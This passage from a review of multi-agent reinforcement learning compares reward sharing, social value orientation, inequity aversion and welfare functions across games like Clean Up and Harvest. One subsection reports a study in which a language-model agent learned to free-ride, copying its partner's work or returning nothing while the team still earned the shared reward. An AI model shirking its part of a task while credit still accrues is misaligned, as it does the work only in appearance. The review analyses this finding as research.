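| Environment | Agents | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Smallest sufficient ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 2 | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 | 0.5 |
| Harvest Open | 7 | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 | 1 |
| Harvest Closed | 7 | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 | 0.75 |
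| Harvest Partnership | 7 | 69 | 136 | 292 | 328 | 342 | 0.75 |
| Clean Up | 7 | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 | 0.5 |
| Coop Mining | 6 | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 | 0.25 |
| Mushrooms | 5 | 232 | 342 | 415 | 410 | 398 | 0.5 |
| Gift Refinement | 5 | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma Arena | 5 | 144 | 233 | 260 | 226 | 227 | 0.5 |

Sharing all rewards was usually a good choice in these environments. The common reward gave the highest return in five of the nine, and came within 4 per cent of the best in Coop Mining and Mushrooms. It was clearly worse only in Clean Up, where a ratio of 0.5 gave an 84 per cent higher return and where Radke and colleagues also found full sharing inadequate. It may also have been worse in Prisoner's Dilemma Arena, where the same ratio gave a 15 per cent higher return.

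The 95 per cent rule can make small differences look important. At a ratio of 0.75, Harvest Open reached 94 per cent of its best return, while the other two Harvest maps each reached 96 per cent. The claim that Harvest Open needs a fully common reward therefore depends on a shortfall of about one percentage point. Guo and colleagues suggest that restraint is harder without separate rooms, which may be true and is supported by the gap at lower ratios.

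The returns also varied between runs. In Clean Up, the standard deviation was 340 at a ratio of 0.5 and 410 at 0.75. Guo and colleagues don't state how many runs these figures come from, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

Gift Refinement shows that payoffs alone don't explain the results. When an agent gives away a token, it loses 1 and the recipient gains 3, so the agent does better by giving once the ratio exceeds 1/3. Coins has the same threshold, because an agent that takes the other's coin gains 1 while the other loses 3, counting the coin it would have collected itself. At a ratio of 0.5, Coins reached 99 per cent of its best return, but Gift Refinement reached only 59 per cent.

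Guo and colleagues attribute the poor result in Gift Refinement to strong incentives to free-ride. By this arithmetic, though, giving away a token already brings the giver a net gain of 0.5 at a ratio of 0.5, at least while the recipient has room for more tokens. The gain rises to 1.25 at a ratio of 0.75 and 2 under a common reward. Perhaps the agents needed a gain large enough to notice. If so, more sharing would make the right action easier to learn, the reverse of its effect in Clean Up.

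The same agents also learned with rewards based on social value orientation (SVO), a psychological measure of how someone trades their own payoff against others'. Each agent received its own reward minus a penalty for missing a target angle. The agent's actual angle is the arctangent of the ratio of the others' average reward to its own. This angle is 45° when the rewards are equal and 90° when the others get everything.

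Return was highest at a target angle of 90° in all nine environments. In Clean Up it was 51 at 45°, 1,060 at 67.5° and 1,411 at 90°. An agent with a target of 90° still receives its own reward in full, so this result is consistent with the peak at a ratio of 0.5. A target of 0° penalises an agent when others earn anything, unlike plain self-interest. This may explain why the return in Coins was 12 at 0° but 39 with individual rewards. In every environment, the best angle gave a lower return than the best exchange ratio.

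### Free-riding in language models

Credit assignment failures and free-riding are easy to confuse under a common reward. A defector in a social dilemma gains by leaving the work to others, but an agent with a common reward lowers its own reward when it stops doing useful work, unless effort carries a private cost. If it idles anyway, it may not have learned that its work matters, or it may have settled into an arrangement where a partner does everything.

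*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) reports finding arrangements in which one agent free-rides on another across many benchmarks for learning agents. It proves that in a symmetric two-player game these arrangements become less lopsided, and eventually disappear, as players grow more wary of unexpected behaviour by their partners. A free-rider depends heavily on its partner, so a wary agent has a reason to put in some effort of its own.

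Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied pairs of language models that solved maths problems in turns. One agent planned and monitored the work, and the other carried it out. Training rewarded both agents only for the final answer. The second agent became lazy, increasingly copying or summarising what the first had written, or returning nothing.

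Zhang and colleagues measured this by blocking the model's access to one message and checking how much the next message changed. The second agent's influence fell sharply during training. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 75.0 to 74.4 per cent, a difference of only three of the 500 problems, so the loss of influence is the better evidence.

Zhang and colleagues traced part of the cause to the training algorithm, which divided each conversation's effect on the model by its number of turns. If a two-turn and a four-turn conversation both reached the right answer, each turn of the shorter one counted twice as much. Conversations with a lazy agent tended to be shorter, so training favoured them. Removing the division only partly fixed the problem, so they added a reward for each step's estimated influence on what followed.

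A common reward can still work for larger groups of language models. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a chief executive agent hires up to eight specialists. All of them are copies of one model, and training gives every agent the same credit for the group's result. The average score on 16 benchmarks not used in training rose from 46.3 to 51.8 per cent.

This company report shows that training without individual credit can succeed, but not whether it works better than training with individual credit, because it doesn't compare the two. The copies also pool their experience in one set of weights, so a useful action by any agent improves them all, an advantage that separate learners lack. Cooperation explains only part of the benefit of working as a group, since a single agent that could write as much text as the whole organisation achieved about four-fifths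 of the gain.

Developers disagree about how serious the problem is. Zarov and colleagues point out that PPO agents trained only on a team reward have matched methods designed for credit assignment in cooperative games. They add that the developers of another model, Kimi K2.5, trained only the coordinating agent because they considered individual credit too ambiguous and training too unstable.

### The objective or the learning algorithm?

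A group may do badly because the reward favours the wrong behaviour or because the agents failed to learn the behaviour it favours. One way to tell which is to keep the reward the same and change the learning method. Guo and colleagues trained three kinds of learner on the group's common reward. Independent PPO agents each learned from their own observations. In multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), training also used an estimate of future reward based on every agent's observations. Value decomposition networks (VDN) treated the value of the group's actions as a sum of individual values.

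| Learning method | River tiles cleaned in Clean Up | Tokens received in Gift Refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 110 | 28 |
| MAPPO | 134 | 20 |
| VDN | 14 | 0.01 |

No method was best at both tasks. The objective was the same throughout, so the differences in results come from the methods and their settings. In Clean Up, for example, the PPO agents trained in 256 parallel copies of the game and the MAPPO agents in only 4.

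Longer training can also help distinguish slow learning from a bad objective. In the bar problem, performance under the group reward eventually recovered with longer training, but performance under the equal split got worse. A group that never improves is harder to interpret because, as Radke and colleagues point out in their team-size study, independent learners may never reach the best joint behaviour, even with unlimited computation.

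A researcher could find out why such a group is stuck by changing the role of one trained agent while the others carry on as before. In Radke and colleagues' Clean Up, this would mean making one of the four cleaners pick apples. If the group return rose, the agent had failed to detect that switching would increase the common reward, which is a credit assignment problem. If the return fell or stayed the same, the agents would have to change together, and clearer individual credit would not be enough.

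A further test would take agents that had learned the better division of labour while keeping part of their rewards, and continue training them with full sharing. If they kept the arrangement, the common reward could sustain it, and the original agents' problem would be finding it. If they drifted back towards too much cleaning, the shared signal would be too weak even to preserve a good arrangement.

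## Do fairness-based functions do better than a plain sum?

Besides changing how much weight others receive, a designer can replace the plain sum with a rule that also responds to inequality. If researchers score the group by its total return, the sum has the same advantage that the balanced agents had in Phoenix, because it rewards exactly what is being measured. A fairness-based rule can score higher only if agents fail to learn the behaviour that the sum rewards, as the fully sharing agents did in Clean Up, and if the fairness-based reward is easier to learn from.

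### Envy and guilt

Inequity aversion penalises an agent both for earning less than others and for earning more. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed it in 1999 as a model of how people behave in laboratory games. For N agents with payoffs r_1 to r_N, agent i's utility is

U_i = r_i − (α / (N − 1)) Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − (β / (N − 1)) Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

Both sums run over all the other agents j. The first penalty, with strength α, is a simple model of envy, and the second, with strength β, is a simple model of guilt.

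The formula is a weighted sum whose weights depend on the agent's rank. An agent ahead of everyone else scores (1 − β) times its own payoff plus β times the others' average payoff. An agent behind everyone else scores (1 + α) times its own payoff minus α times the others' average payoff, so its score rises when their payoffs fall.

In the donation game with b = 5 and c = 2, a player's utilities are:

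| Other player | Utility of donating | Utility of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Donates | 3 | 5 − 7β |
| Refuses | −2 − 7α | 0 |

An inequity-averse player donates to a partner that donates if its guilt weight β is at least 2/7 (about 0.29), but it never donates to a partner that refuses. Guilt therefore turns the donation game into a stag hunt, in which both players may still refuse because neither trusts the other. A player that uses a weighted sum needs to put the same weight on its partner before it donates, but it then donates whether or not the partner does.

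Hughes and colleagues, in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted the formula to games with many steps. Agents seldom pick apples at the same moment, so comparing rewards step by step would make every apple look like an injustice. Each agent instead compares running totals that fade over time:

e_t = γλ e_(t−1) + r_t

Here r_t is the reward at step t, γ is the agent's discount factor, and λ sets how quickly old rewards fade. This smoothing also explains how a small guilt weight, β, can have a large effect. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. An apple stays in the running total, so the agent is penalized for it again at each later step. If γλ were 0.9, the penalties for one apple would add up to ten times the first one, and a β of 0.05 would have roughly the effect of 0.5.

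### Why guilt suits one dilemma and envy another

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents in Clean Up and in Harvest, where apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby. In both games, an agent could also fine another, which lowered its own reward by 1 and the other agent's by 50.

| Game | Guilt | Envy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | Large improvement over selfish agents | No improvement |
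| Harvest | Small improvement | Larger improvement, even with one envious agent in five |

In Clean Up, a guilty apple picker quickly learns that cleaning reduces its penalty, because a cleaner river gives the others more to eat. Two of the five agents in the guilty groups became regular cleaners. Envy doesn't have this effect, because fining a picker doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

In Harvest, agents need to show restraint rather than do work. Guilt is a noisy signal there because its effect depends on the exact arrangement of apples, which changes quickly. Envy leads agents to fine the fastest harvester at the moment of overharvesting.

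This motive is strong. Suppose an envious agent with α = 5 is g apples behind one agent and level with the other three. Issuing a fine costs it 1 apple and puts it 1 behind those three, which adds 3.75 in envy, but removes an envy penalty of 1.25g. The agent therefore gains by fining anyone more than 3.8 apples ahead. An agent that maximised the sum would count the fine as a loss of 51 apples and would issue it only if it expected to save more than that later.

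Hughes and colleagues tested whether timing matters by delaying the penalties. With the delay, guilt no longer helped in Clean Up, and envious agents no longer policed Harvest effectively. This supports their view that inequity aversion works as an early warning. An agent that takes too many apples is penalised at once, instead of having to connect its behaviour with an empty orchard hundreds of steps later.

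Envious groups in Harvest ate far more apples than selfish groups did, but the fines from policing offset much of the gain in group return. In a separate two-player game, one agent started with twice as many apples as the other, and the poorer agent could press a button that removed all the richer one's remaining apples. Envious agents pressed the button, which reduced inequality by making the richer agent worse off without helping the poorer one. Selfish agents ignored it because they gained nothing by pressing it.

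These experiments show that inequity-averse agents can do better than selfish ones, but they don't include a comparison with agents trained on the sum of everyone's rewards. Hughes and colleagues left out agents trained on this joint reward because they wanted to study how altruism arises, and such training assumes it from the start. They also argue that joint rewards become noisier in larger groups and that agents may not have access to everyone's rewards. The objection about access also applies to their own method, since each inequity-averse agent sees every other agent's smoothed reward at every step.

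### A direct comparison with the sum

Wei and colleagues, in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, did include a sum. They compared four kinds of learner in two-agent versions of Clean Up and Harvest. Selfish agents received their own reward, averaging agents received the mean of both rewards, and inequity-averse agents followed Hughes and colleagues. The fourth kind combined altruism and fairness in one formula:

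u = (a × own^ρ + (1 − a) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

This is a p-mean with unequal weights, in which a is the weight on the agent's own return and ρ plays the part of p. At ρ = 1 it is a weighted sum, and as ρ approaches 0 it becomes a weighted form of Nash welfare. (Wei and colleagues describe ρ = 0 as the setting with no concern for inequality, but in their formula that setting is ρ = 1.)

The agents apply the formula to the total each one will earn from the current step onwards, with later rewards discounted, rather than to the rewards from a single step. This matters because the formula gives lower scores when rewards are unequal. With a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, a step in which the agent picks one apple and its partner picks none would score only 0.002, so picking apples would seem almost worthless. If both agents have returns of 100 over the rest of the episode, the score is 100.

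The table shows group return per step. The equality scores here follow the standard formula, while Wei and colleagues scale their measure so that it is 0 when one agent takes everything.

| Learner | Clean Up: return | Clean Up: equality | Harvest: return | Harvest: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.995 |
| Averaged reward | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.965 |
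| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 0.885 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

Inequity aversion alone gave a lower group return than the averaged reward in both games, and in Harvest it did worse than selfishness. The combined rule beat the averaged reward by 72 per cent in Clean Up and 24 per cent in Harvest. The Clean Up figures are averages over ten runs of a version in which the cleaning beam failed half the time. The Harvest figures appear to come from one run per method, so they are much weaker evidence. The printed row for the combined rule in Clean Up contains a stray number, so its equality score is probably, but not certainly, read correctly.

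In Clean Up, all ten pairs trained on the averaged reward ended up with one agent cleaning and the other taking about 97 per cent of the apples. Under the combined rule, both agents cleaned in nine runs out of ten. Both kinds of pair did almost the same amount of cleaning, but each unit of cleaning led to 1.03 units of reward under the combined rule and 0.64 under the averaged reward. The averaged-reward pairs may have earned less because one agent could not pick all the apples that grew.

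The combined rule breaks up such an arrangement because its formula gives more weight to apples for the agent that has fewer. For a picker with 97 per cent of the apples, one more apple for its partner is worth about 38 times as much as one more for itself, while for the cleaner it is worth about a seventh as much. Both agents therefore gain if the cleaner starts picking. The averaged reward counts every apple equally, so a change increases it only if the total rises, and the agents must discover for themselves which changes do that.

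However, the comparison changes the weights as well as the rule. The combined rule gave the partner a weight of 0.7 and the agent itself 0.3, while the averaged reward weighted them equally. Wei and colleagues also tuned a and ρ, whereas an equal average has no such values to tune.

Further tests help separate the effect of the weights from that of the rule's form. With *a* held at 0.3 in Clean Up, lowering ρ from 1 to −0.2 did not significantly change how much the agents cleaned, but it led them to share the work and the apples more evenly. In Harvest with five agents, varying ρ between 1 and −1 made no significant difference to performance. A ρ of −10 helped a little, although the agents still overharvested. In two-agent Harvest, putting less weight on an agent's own return prevented the late-training decline in performance seen with more selfish agents. The weight on others seems to have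 mattered more in Harvest, while in Clean Up the form of the rule affected who did the work.

Dividing work more equally does not always make a group more productive. In the six-agent version of Clean Up that Radke and colleagues studied, the best groups had two full-time cleaners and four pickers, so pressure to equalise what each agent picks could disrupt a good division of labour.

### Teams that serve many users

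In *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2020) apply welfare functions to a system's users instead of its agents, because an agent such as a traffic light gains nothing itself but affects drivers who may fare very differently. They tested a generalised Gini function, in which each user's weight is half that of the next worse-off user, and a p-mean with p = 0.1, which is close to Nash welfare.

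Training on such a function amounts to maximising a weighted sum whose weights keep changing. At each update, the learner asks how much welfare would rise if each user's expected return rose slightly. For users who currently expect 1, 4 and 10, the relative weights are:

| Function | User with 1 | User with 4 | User with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Generalised Gini | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
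| p-mean with p = 0.1 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

If the third user falls behind the others, its weight rises. A sum with fixed weights doesn't adjust this way, and if a designer raises the weight on one neglected user, the agents may start to neglect another.

Zimmer and colleagues found that simply replacing an agent's reward with a fair function worked poorly, because the agent received signals about everyone at once and could not tell which results it had caused. They gave each agent two policies instead. The first learns to earn reward for the agent's own users. The second takes as input the first policy's recommendation and how neighbouring agents' users are doing, and learns to raise welfare. Agents mostly use the first policy early in training and stop using it to choose actions halfway through. Compared with training directly on the fair function, this design raised total income and the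 lowest individual income, and reduced inequality. Performance fell when they replaced the first policy with an untrained one, so the benefit came from what that policy had learned.

They ran each method five times and measured inequality by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The results differed by environment:

- In Matthew Effect, ten agents collect resources, and those that collect more grow larger and faster. The Gini version achieved a higher total and less inequality than an earlier fairness method called FEN. The p-mean version improved on FEN's lowest income but not on its coefficient of variation.
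- In a traffic simulation with nine junctions, the Gini version had the lowest waiting times. Agents that each cared only about their own junction did worse than lights on a fixed cycle.
- In a data centre with 16 computers, the Gini version kept total bandwidth high and was less unequal than FEN. Giving every computer the same fixed bandwidth was the most equal policy, but it carried less traffic than the Gini version.

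In the traffic experiment, a version of the fair learner in which agents communicated only with neighbours had lower total and maximum waiting times, and less inequality, than WQMIX, a standard method for cooperative teams. The two methods differ in their networks and training as well as their welfare functions, so the welfare function may not be the reason for the lower total.

Job Scheduling allows a closer comparison. Zimmer and colleagues changed the objective of COMA, another standard method for cooperative teams, to the Gini function. This version and a second Gini learner with a central estimate of value produced the lowest inequality, while WQMIX achieved a good total but the highest inequality. The central methods did poorly in Matthew Effect, which had more agents to track.

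All these learners compute welfare from each user's expected return. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that taking expectations first is necessary to guarantee fair treatment, and criticises Fan and colleagues for computing welfare in each episode and then taking its expectation. "Necessary" is too strong, because taking expectations first makes a policy that gives everything to a randomly chosen user look perfectly fair. The two sides disagree about whether giving users an equal chance is enough for fairness.

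Fan and colleagues also found that a learner trained on Nash welfare did substantially better in two simulated environments than the best policy any fixed weighted sum could produce. They scored both by Nash welfare, though, so this time the scoring favored the fairness-based function.

### When the agent counts harm differently

A rule can also be designed to avoid harm without aiming for equality. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) adds a term to an agent's reward based on the state in which the agent leaves the world for others. The term can be the others' average expected return, the expected return of the worst-off, or an average that counts losses but ignores gains.

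Suppose two other agents each expect a return of 5, and an action would raise one to 9 and lower the other to 4. The average rises from 5 to 6.5, so the first term counts in favour of the action. The worst-off agent's return falls from 5 to 4, so the second term counts against it. The third term also counts against it, because it replaces the 9 with 5, giving an average of 4.5. Raising the worst-off agent from 5 to 6 would increase the second term but not the third, which reflects only losses from the starting returns, however unequal those are.

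Weights that make sense in a sum can have the opposite effect in a maximin rule, which maximizes the smallest return. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues multiply each agent's return by a "caring coefficient" before taking the minimum. If two agents expect returns of 4 and 6, equal coefficients prioritize the first agent. Doubling the first agent's coefficient turns its 4 into 8, so the rule prioritizes the second agent instead. The coefficients work as intended when returns are negative, for example when each agent receives a penalty for every step.

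### How many policies cover every function?

If the choice of function made little difference, a policy trained for one would do well on the others. Kim and colleagues tested this for p-means using their sets of policies. Each score is again a set's worst result across all values of p. The last column shows sets of three policies, each of which is best for its own randomly chosen p.

| Environment | One policy | Two policies | Three policies | Three at random p |
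|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health calls | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Disaster aid | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Taxi | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.65 |

Four well-chosen policies were enough to reach at least 99 per cent of the best welfare in the disaster problem. Five were enough in the health problem, and ten reached 99 per cent in the taxi problem. The choice of p still mattered in the taxi problem, where three-policy sets from random values of p did much worse.

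The method starts with a very negative p, where the p-mean nearly equals the smallest return, and finds the best policy for it. It then raises p until that policy no longer achieves the required fraction q of the best welfare, and adds a new policy at that point. The number of policies grows at most in proportion to ln κ / ln(1/q), where κ is the largest possible reward divided by the smallest. The number of people affected does not appear in this limit.

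This is because the best achievable welfare can rise by a factor of at most κ as p increases, and each new policy uses up part of that rise. For κ = 10 and q = 0.9, the expression is about 22. The limit also means that when everyone's reward lies between 1 and 2, any policy scores at least 0.5 on every p-mean, so a high score may reflect the narrow range of rewards more than a good policy.

Kim and colleagues compared policies only with others in a set they had already trained, so a better policy outside that set could lower the scores. Finding the right values of p for the five disaster policies with a score of 1.00 took 62 searches, each for the best policy at a given p. A method requiring less computation scored 0.92 after two searches, but further searches did not improve its score.

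Policies with similar welfare scores can differ greatly in whom they help. In the health problem, three policies from one set helped different age and education groups, although together they covered every p-mean reasonably well. A manager choosing among them might care more about who receives the calls than about the value of p. These results also come from problems where one central policy affects several people. They don't show that several learning agents would reach similar outcomes under different functions, since each agent's reward also affects how the others learn.

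### What equality costs when agents differ

Inequity aversion treats a gap in rewards as a sign that somebody is taking too much. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) shows how this assumption fails when agents earn different amounts for the same behaviour. In its version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the second prisoner has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence.

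| Outcome | First prisoner's years | Second prisoner's years | Gap | Gap after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Only the second defects | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Only the first defects | 0 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Both defect | 2 | 7 | 5 | 0 |

When both prisoners cooperate, the second can narrow the gap between their results from 5 to 2 by defecting, so envy gives it another reason to defect. Demir and colleagues remove this incentive by rescaling each agent's results so that its worst outcome is 0 and its best is 1. The prisoners' results are then equal when both cooperate, and defecting puts the defector ahead, so guilt gives it a reason not to defect.

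In longer games, the agents rescale their smoothed rewards by the lowest and highest values they have had so far. This can hide exploitation as well as natural differences. If others have always kept an agent poor, it reaches the top of its own range whenever it does slightly better than usual, and the rule then treats it as doing well.

Demir and colleagues made two further changes. Agents with more influence on the environment usually received a larger penalty for inequality. Agents also no longer received everyone's rewards automatically. Instead, they learned the rewards of agents they could see, and those agents passed on their latest estimates of the rest.

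They tested the changes on inequity aversion and on social value orientation (SVO) with a target angle of 45°, which rewards equality. Each method had ten runs in four environments:

- In Coins with unequal rewards, one agent earned 1.5 per coin and the other 0.5. Selfish agents took every coin and averaged a return of about zero. Inequity aversion helped somewhat and SVO helped little. With the changes, agents collected mostly their own coins and earned more.
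- In Coins with unequal effects, one agent's thefts made only its own colour of coin appear for 25 steps. The revised rules reached cooperation faster than the originals.
- In Harvest with unequal rewards, five agents earned 1.5 per apple and five earned 0.5. Under inequity aversion, the low earners received such large penalties for being behind that they stopped moving, and the high earners took the remaining apples. Under SVO, the low earners zapped the high earners, which removed them from the game for 25 steps. The revised rules ended both problems.
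- In Harvest with unequal weapons, five agents could zap a wider area. Inequity aversion raised returns but widened the gap between the two types, and the revised rules closed it.

The experiments do not show which change caused the improvement, because Demir and colleagues introduced all three together. In Coins with unequal rewards, for example, they multiplied the inequality penalties by 4 for the low earner and 12 for the high earner. Some increase was necessary because rescaled gaps cannot exceed 1, but the stronger penalties may also have made the revised agents cooperate more. The tests also did not include agents trained on a plain sum. Such agents would at least have no reason to steal in Coins. When the low earner takes the high earner's coin, it gains 0.5 and the other loses 3, so the total falls by 2.5 while the gap narrows by 3.5.

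But maximizing a plain sum can also solve unequal Harvest, in a way that would disadvantage the low earners. Suppose the group can safely eat 100 apples.

| Function | Apples for the five high earners | Apples for the five low earners | Reward for each high and low earner | Group return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 100 | 0 | 30 and 0 | 150 |
| Nash welfare | 50 | 50 | 15 and 5 | 100 |
| Maximin | 25 | 75 | 7.5 and 7.5 | 75 |

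Each apple that moves from a high earner to a low earner lowers the group's total by 1, so equal rewards halve the total. But in Wei and colleagues' Clean Up, equality raised the total, because the lone cleaner could pick apples as well as its partner, and sharing both jobs produced more apples from about the same amount of cleaning.

Nash welfare divides the apples equally because multiplying one agent's rewards by a positive constant doesn't change which division scores highest. It therefore corrects for differences in reward scale without the record of past highs and lows that Demir and colleagues' agents need, provided that zero reward means the same thing for every agent.

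## What happens when agents with different functions meet?

Most of the experiments so far gave every agent in a group the same decision function. These experiments show which function a group should adopt together, but not how an agent will fare if it uses that function among agents that use different ones. Suppose agents in a large group meet at random and play the donation game with b = 5 and c = 2. Cooperators always donate and defectors never do.

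| Share of defectors | Cooperator's average payoff | Defector's average payoff | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | – | 3 |
| 25% | 1.75 | 3.75 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 75% | −0.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 100% | – | 0 | 0 |

A group made up entirely of cooperators does far better than one made up entirely of defectors. In every mixed group, though, a defector earns 2 more than a cooperator, because the cooperator gives up 2 to donate. Once defectors make up more than 40 per cent of the group, even they earn less than the 3 that everyone earns in a fully cooperative group.

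The defectors' lead depends on agents meeting at random. If a fraction r of each agent's meetings are with its own type and the rest are random, a cooperator receives 5r more in donations than a defector, so it does better overall when r exceeds 2/5. Cooperators can also win in a mixed group if they stop helping defectors.

### Who gains from whom?

Whether an agent gains or loses from its concern for others can depend on which agents it meets. *Social Value Orientation and Integral Emotions in Multi-Agent Systems* (Collins, Houghton and Ajmeri, 2023) uses Colored Trails, a negotiation game in which two agents need coloured chips to cross a board. One agent proposes a swap, and the other accepts or rejects it. Altruistic agents consider only their partner's score, selfish agents only their own, and cooperative agents the sum of both. Each society had 300 agents, which met in random pairs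 over 1,000 time steps.

| Society | Altruistic | Cooperative | Selfish | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic and cooperative | 13.9 | 18.7 | – | 16.3 |
| Cooperative and selfish | – | 14.6 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Altruistic and selfish | 7.9 | – | 22.6 | 15.3 |
| All three | 9.3 | 16.5 | 21.8 | 15.9 |

Cooperative agents fell behind selfish agents but profited from altruistic ones, even though their own function stayed the same. An altruist offers whatever helps its partner most, and a cooperative partner accepts any offer that raises the total, no matter how little the altruist keeps.

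In a second version, each agent also had an emotional state between −1 and 1, which rose when it reached its goal and fell when it didn't. The further this state was from zero, the more often the agent set aside its usual function. A contented agent sought equal scores, while a frustrated one sought an advantage over whichever partner it met next. In the society with all three types, the altruists' average rose from 9.3 to 14.0 and the selfish agents' average fell from 21.8 to 17.2. Inequality fell sharply in all four societies. The average score did not change significantly in two of them and fell by about 3 per cent in the other two.

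Collins and colleagues conclude that agents can reduce inequality by adapting to their results. But agents that spend much of their time on the same two policies will end up with more similar scores whatever makes them switch. In *Human Influences on Decision Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, Collins (2025) himself describes the idea as diluting the harm that some orientations do. A version that switched policies at random would show whether the emotional trigger matters. Under the printed formulas for choosing an offer, the contented agent widens the gap in scores, which is the reverse of what the text describes. This is probably a slip, but it leaves some doubt about which rule the agents followed.

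### When agents choose their partners

Partner choice could give cooperators the non-random meetings they need. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) tested this in a Prisoner's Dilemma where two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while its partner gets 0. The study trained 16 learning agents for 30,000 episodes. In each episode, every agent saw everyone's last move, chose a partner and played one round with it.

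Selfish agents learned from their own payoffs. The four prosocial types had other rewards:

- Utilitarian agents received the sum of both payoffs.
- Equality agents received 1 when the payoffs were equal and 0 when one player defected alone.
- Kind agents received 5 whenever they cooperated.
- Norm-following agents lost 5 if they defected against a partner whose last move was to cooperate, and otherwise received 0.

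Four antisocial types had the opposite aims. Each population contained eight agents of one type and one of each other type.

Cooperation was highest, at about 70 per cent, when most agents were utilitarian or kind. It was only 60 per cent when most were norm followers, although the norm followers almost always cooperated. They had learned to pick partners that had just defected, and those partners exploited them.

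This choice makes sense under the norm followers' reward. During training, agents moved at random in 5 per cent of games, so they defected by accident in about 2.5 per cent. With a partner that had just cooperated, the expected penalty was 0.025 × 5 = 0.125 per game. With a partner that had just defected, it was zero, and the reward did not include the payoff that the norm follower lost. Norm followers had the lowest game payoffs of any type, but they often scored well by their own function. Their choices also gave the aggressive agents more games, which lowered the cooperation rate of the whole population.

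The selfish agent cooperated most among equality agents, nearly 40 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent among utilitarians. Tennant and colleagues attribute the higher rate to the equality agents' own cooperation rate of about 40 per cent. But a selfish agent has no reason to cooperate with a partner that cooperates 40 per cent of the time regardless of the agent's moves. More likely, equality agents tended to copy their partner's last move, because they do best when the two moves match, so a selfish agent that defected would face defection in return. A utilitarian raises the total payoff by 2 when it cooperates, whatever its partner does, so a selfish agent can exploit it without provoking defection.

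Selfish and antisocial agents generally earned higher game payoffs than prosocial ones. This may be partly because an agent could not refuse a partner that chose it, so a defector that everyone avoided still got one game per episode with a victim of its choice.

Partner choice works better when some agents retaliate. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) found that agents in a similar set-up with only selfish learners could learn to cooperate, but this required some of them to play much like tit-for-tat, cooperating with cooperators and defecting against defectors. These agents kept the defectors in check, though at certain stages they earned less than full cooperators. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) proves for a mathematical model of such learning that cooperation also cannot emerge without variation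 in the population, since choosing a partner makes no difference if all agents behave alike.

### When successful types multiply

Over many generations, the payoffs in a mixed group can also change its composition. In *Emergence of Cooperative Societies in Evolutionary Games Using a Social Orientation Model* (University of Maryland, undated), Cheng gives each player a target share of the total that it and its partner earn in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The player cooperates when its share so far meets the target and otherwise defects. A fair player, whose target is half, behaves like tit-for-tat. Players with higher payoffs have more offspring, and new types occasionally appear at random.

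The simulated populations went through cycles. Selfish players exploited altruists and replaced them. Fair players then took over, because they cooperated with one another and gave selfish players little to exploit. With few selfish players left, the population drifted towards unconditional cooperation, which let selfish players spread again.

Cheng then varied the payoffs, which were originally 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Raising either number increased the average payoff. A higher reward for mutual cooperation made the players more prosocial, and cooperation was almost complete once the reward reached 4.7. A higher payoff for mutual defection instead divided the society into one cluster of highly selfish players and another of highly cooperative ones.

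A population of only fair and selfish players shows part of the reason. Two fair players each earn the reward R every round, while any pair that includes a selfish player soon settles into mutual defection, where each player earns P. If a fraction f of the population is fair, a fair player's average lead over a selfish one is f(R − P).

| R | P | Fair player's lead when half are fair |
|---|---|---|
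| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

Raising P brings the selfish players' payoff close to that of the fair ones, so selection hardly works against them. This explains how selfish players survive, but not why a highly cooperative cluster survives alongside them. Raising P also means that a high group return can come from a large payoff for defection.

Selfish agents can do worst when others can identify them or refuse to help them. In *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), a simulation of moral evolution with language-model agents, selfish agents did badly in every setting, partly because they attacked one another. Reciprocal agents usually led when everyone's type was visible. When types were hidden, agents who cared about everyone led instead, because judging others took more effort.

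### Training in mixed company

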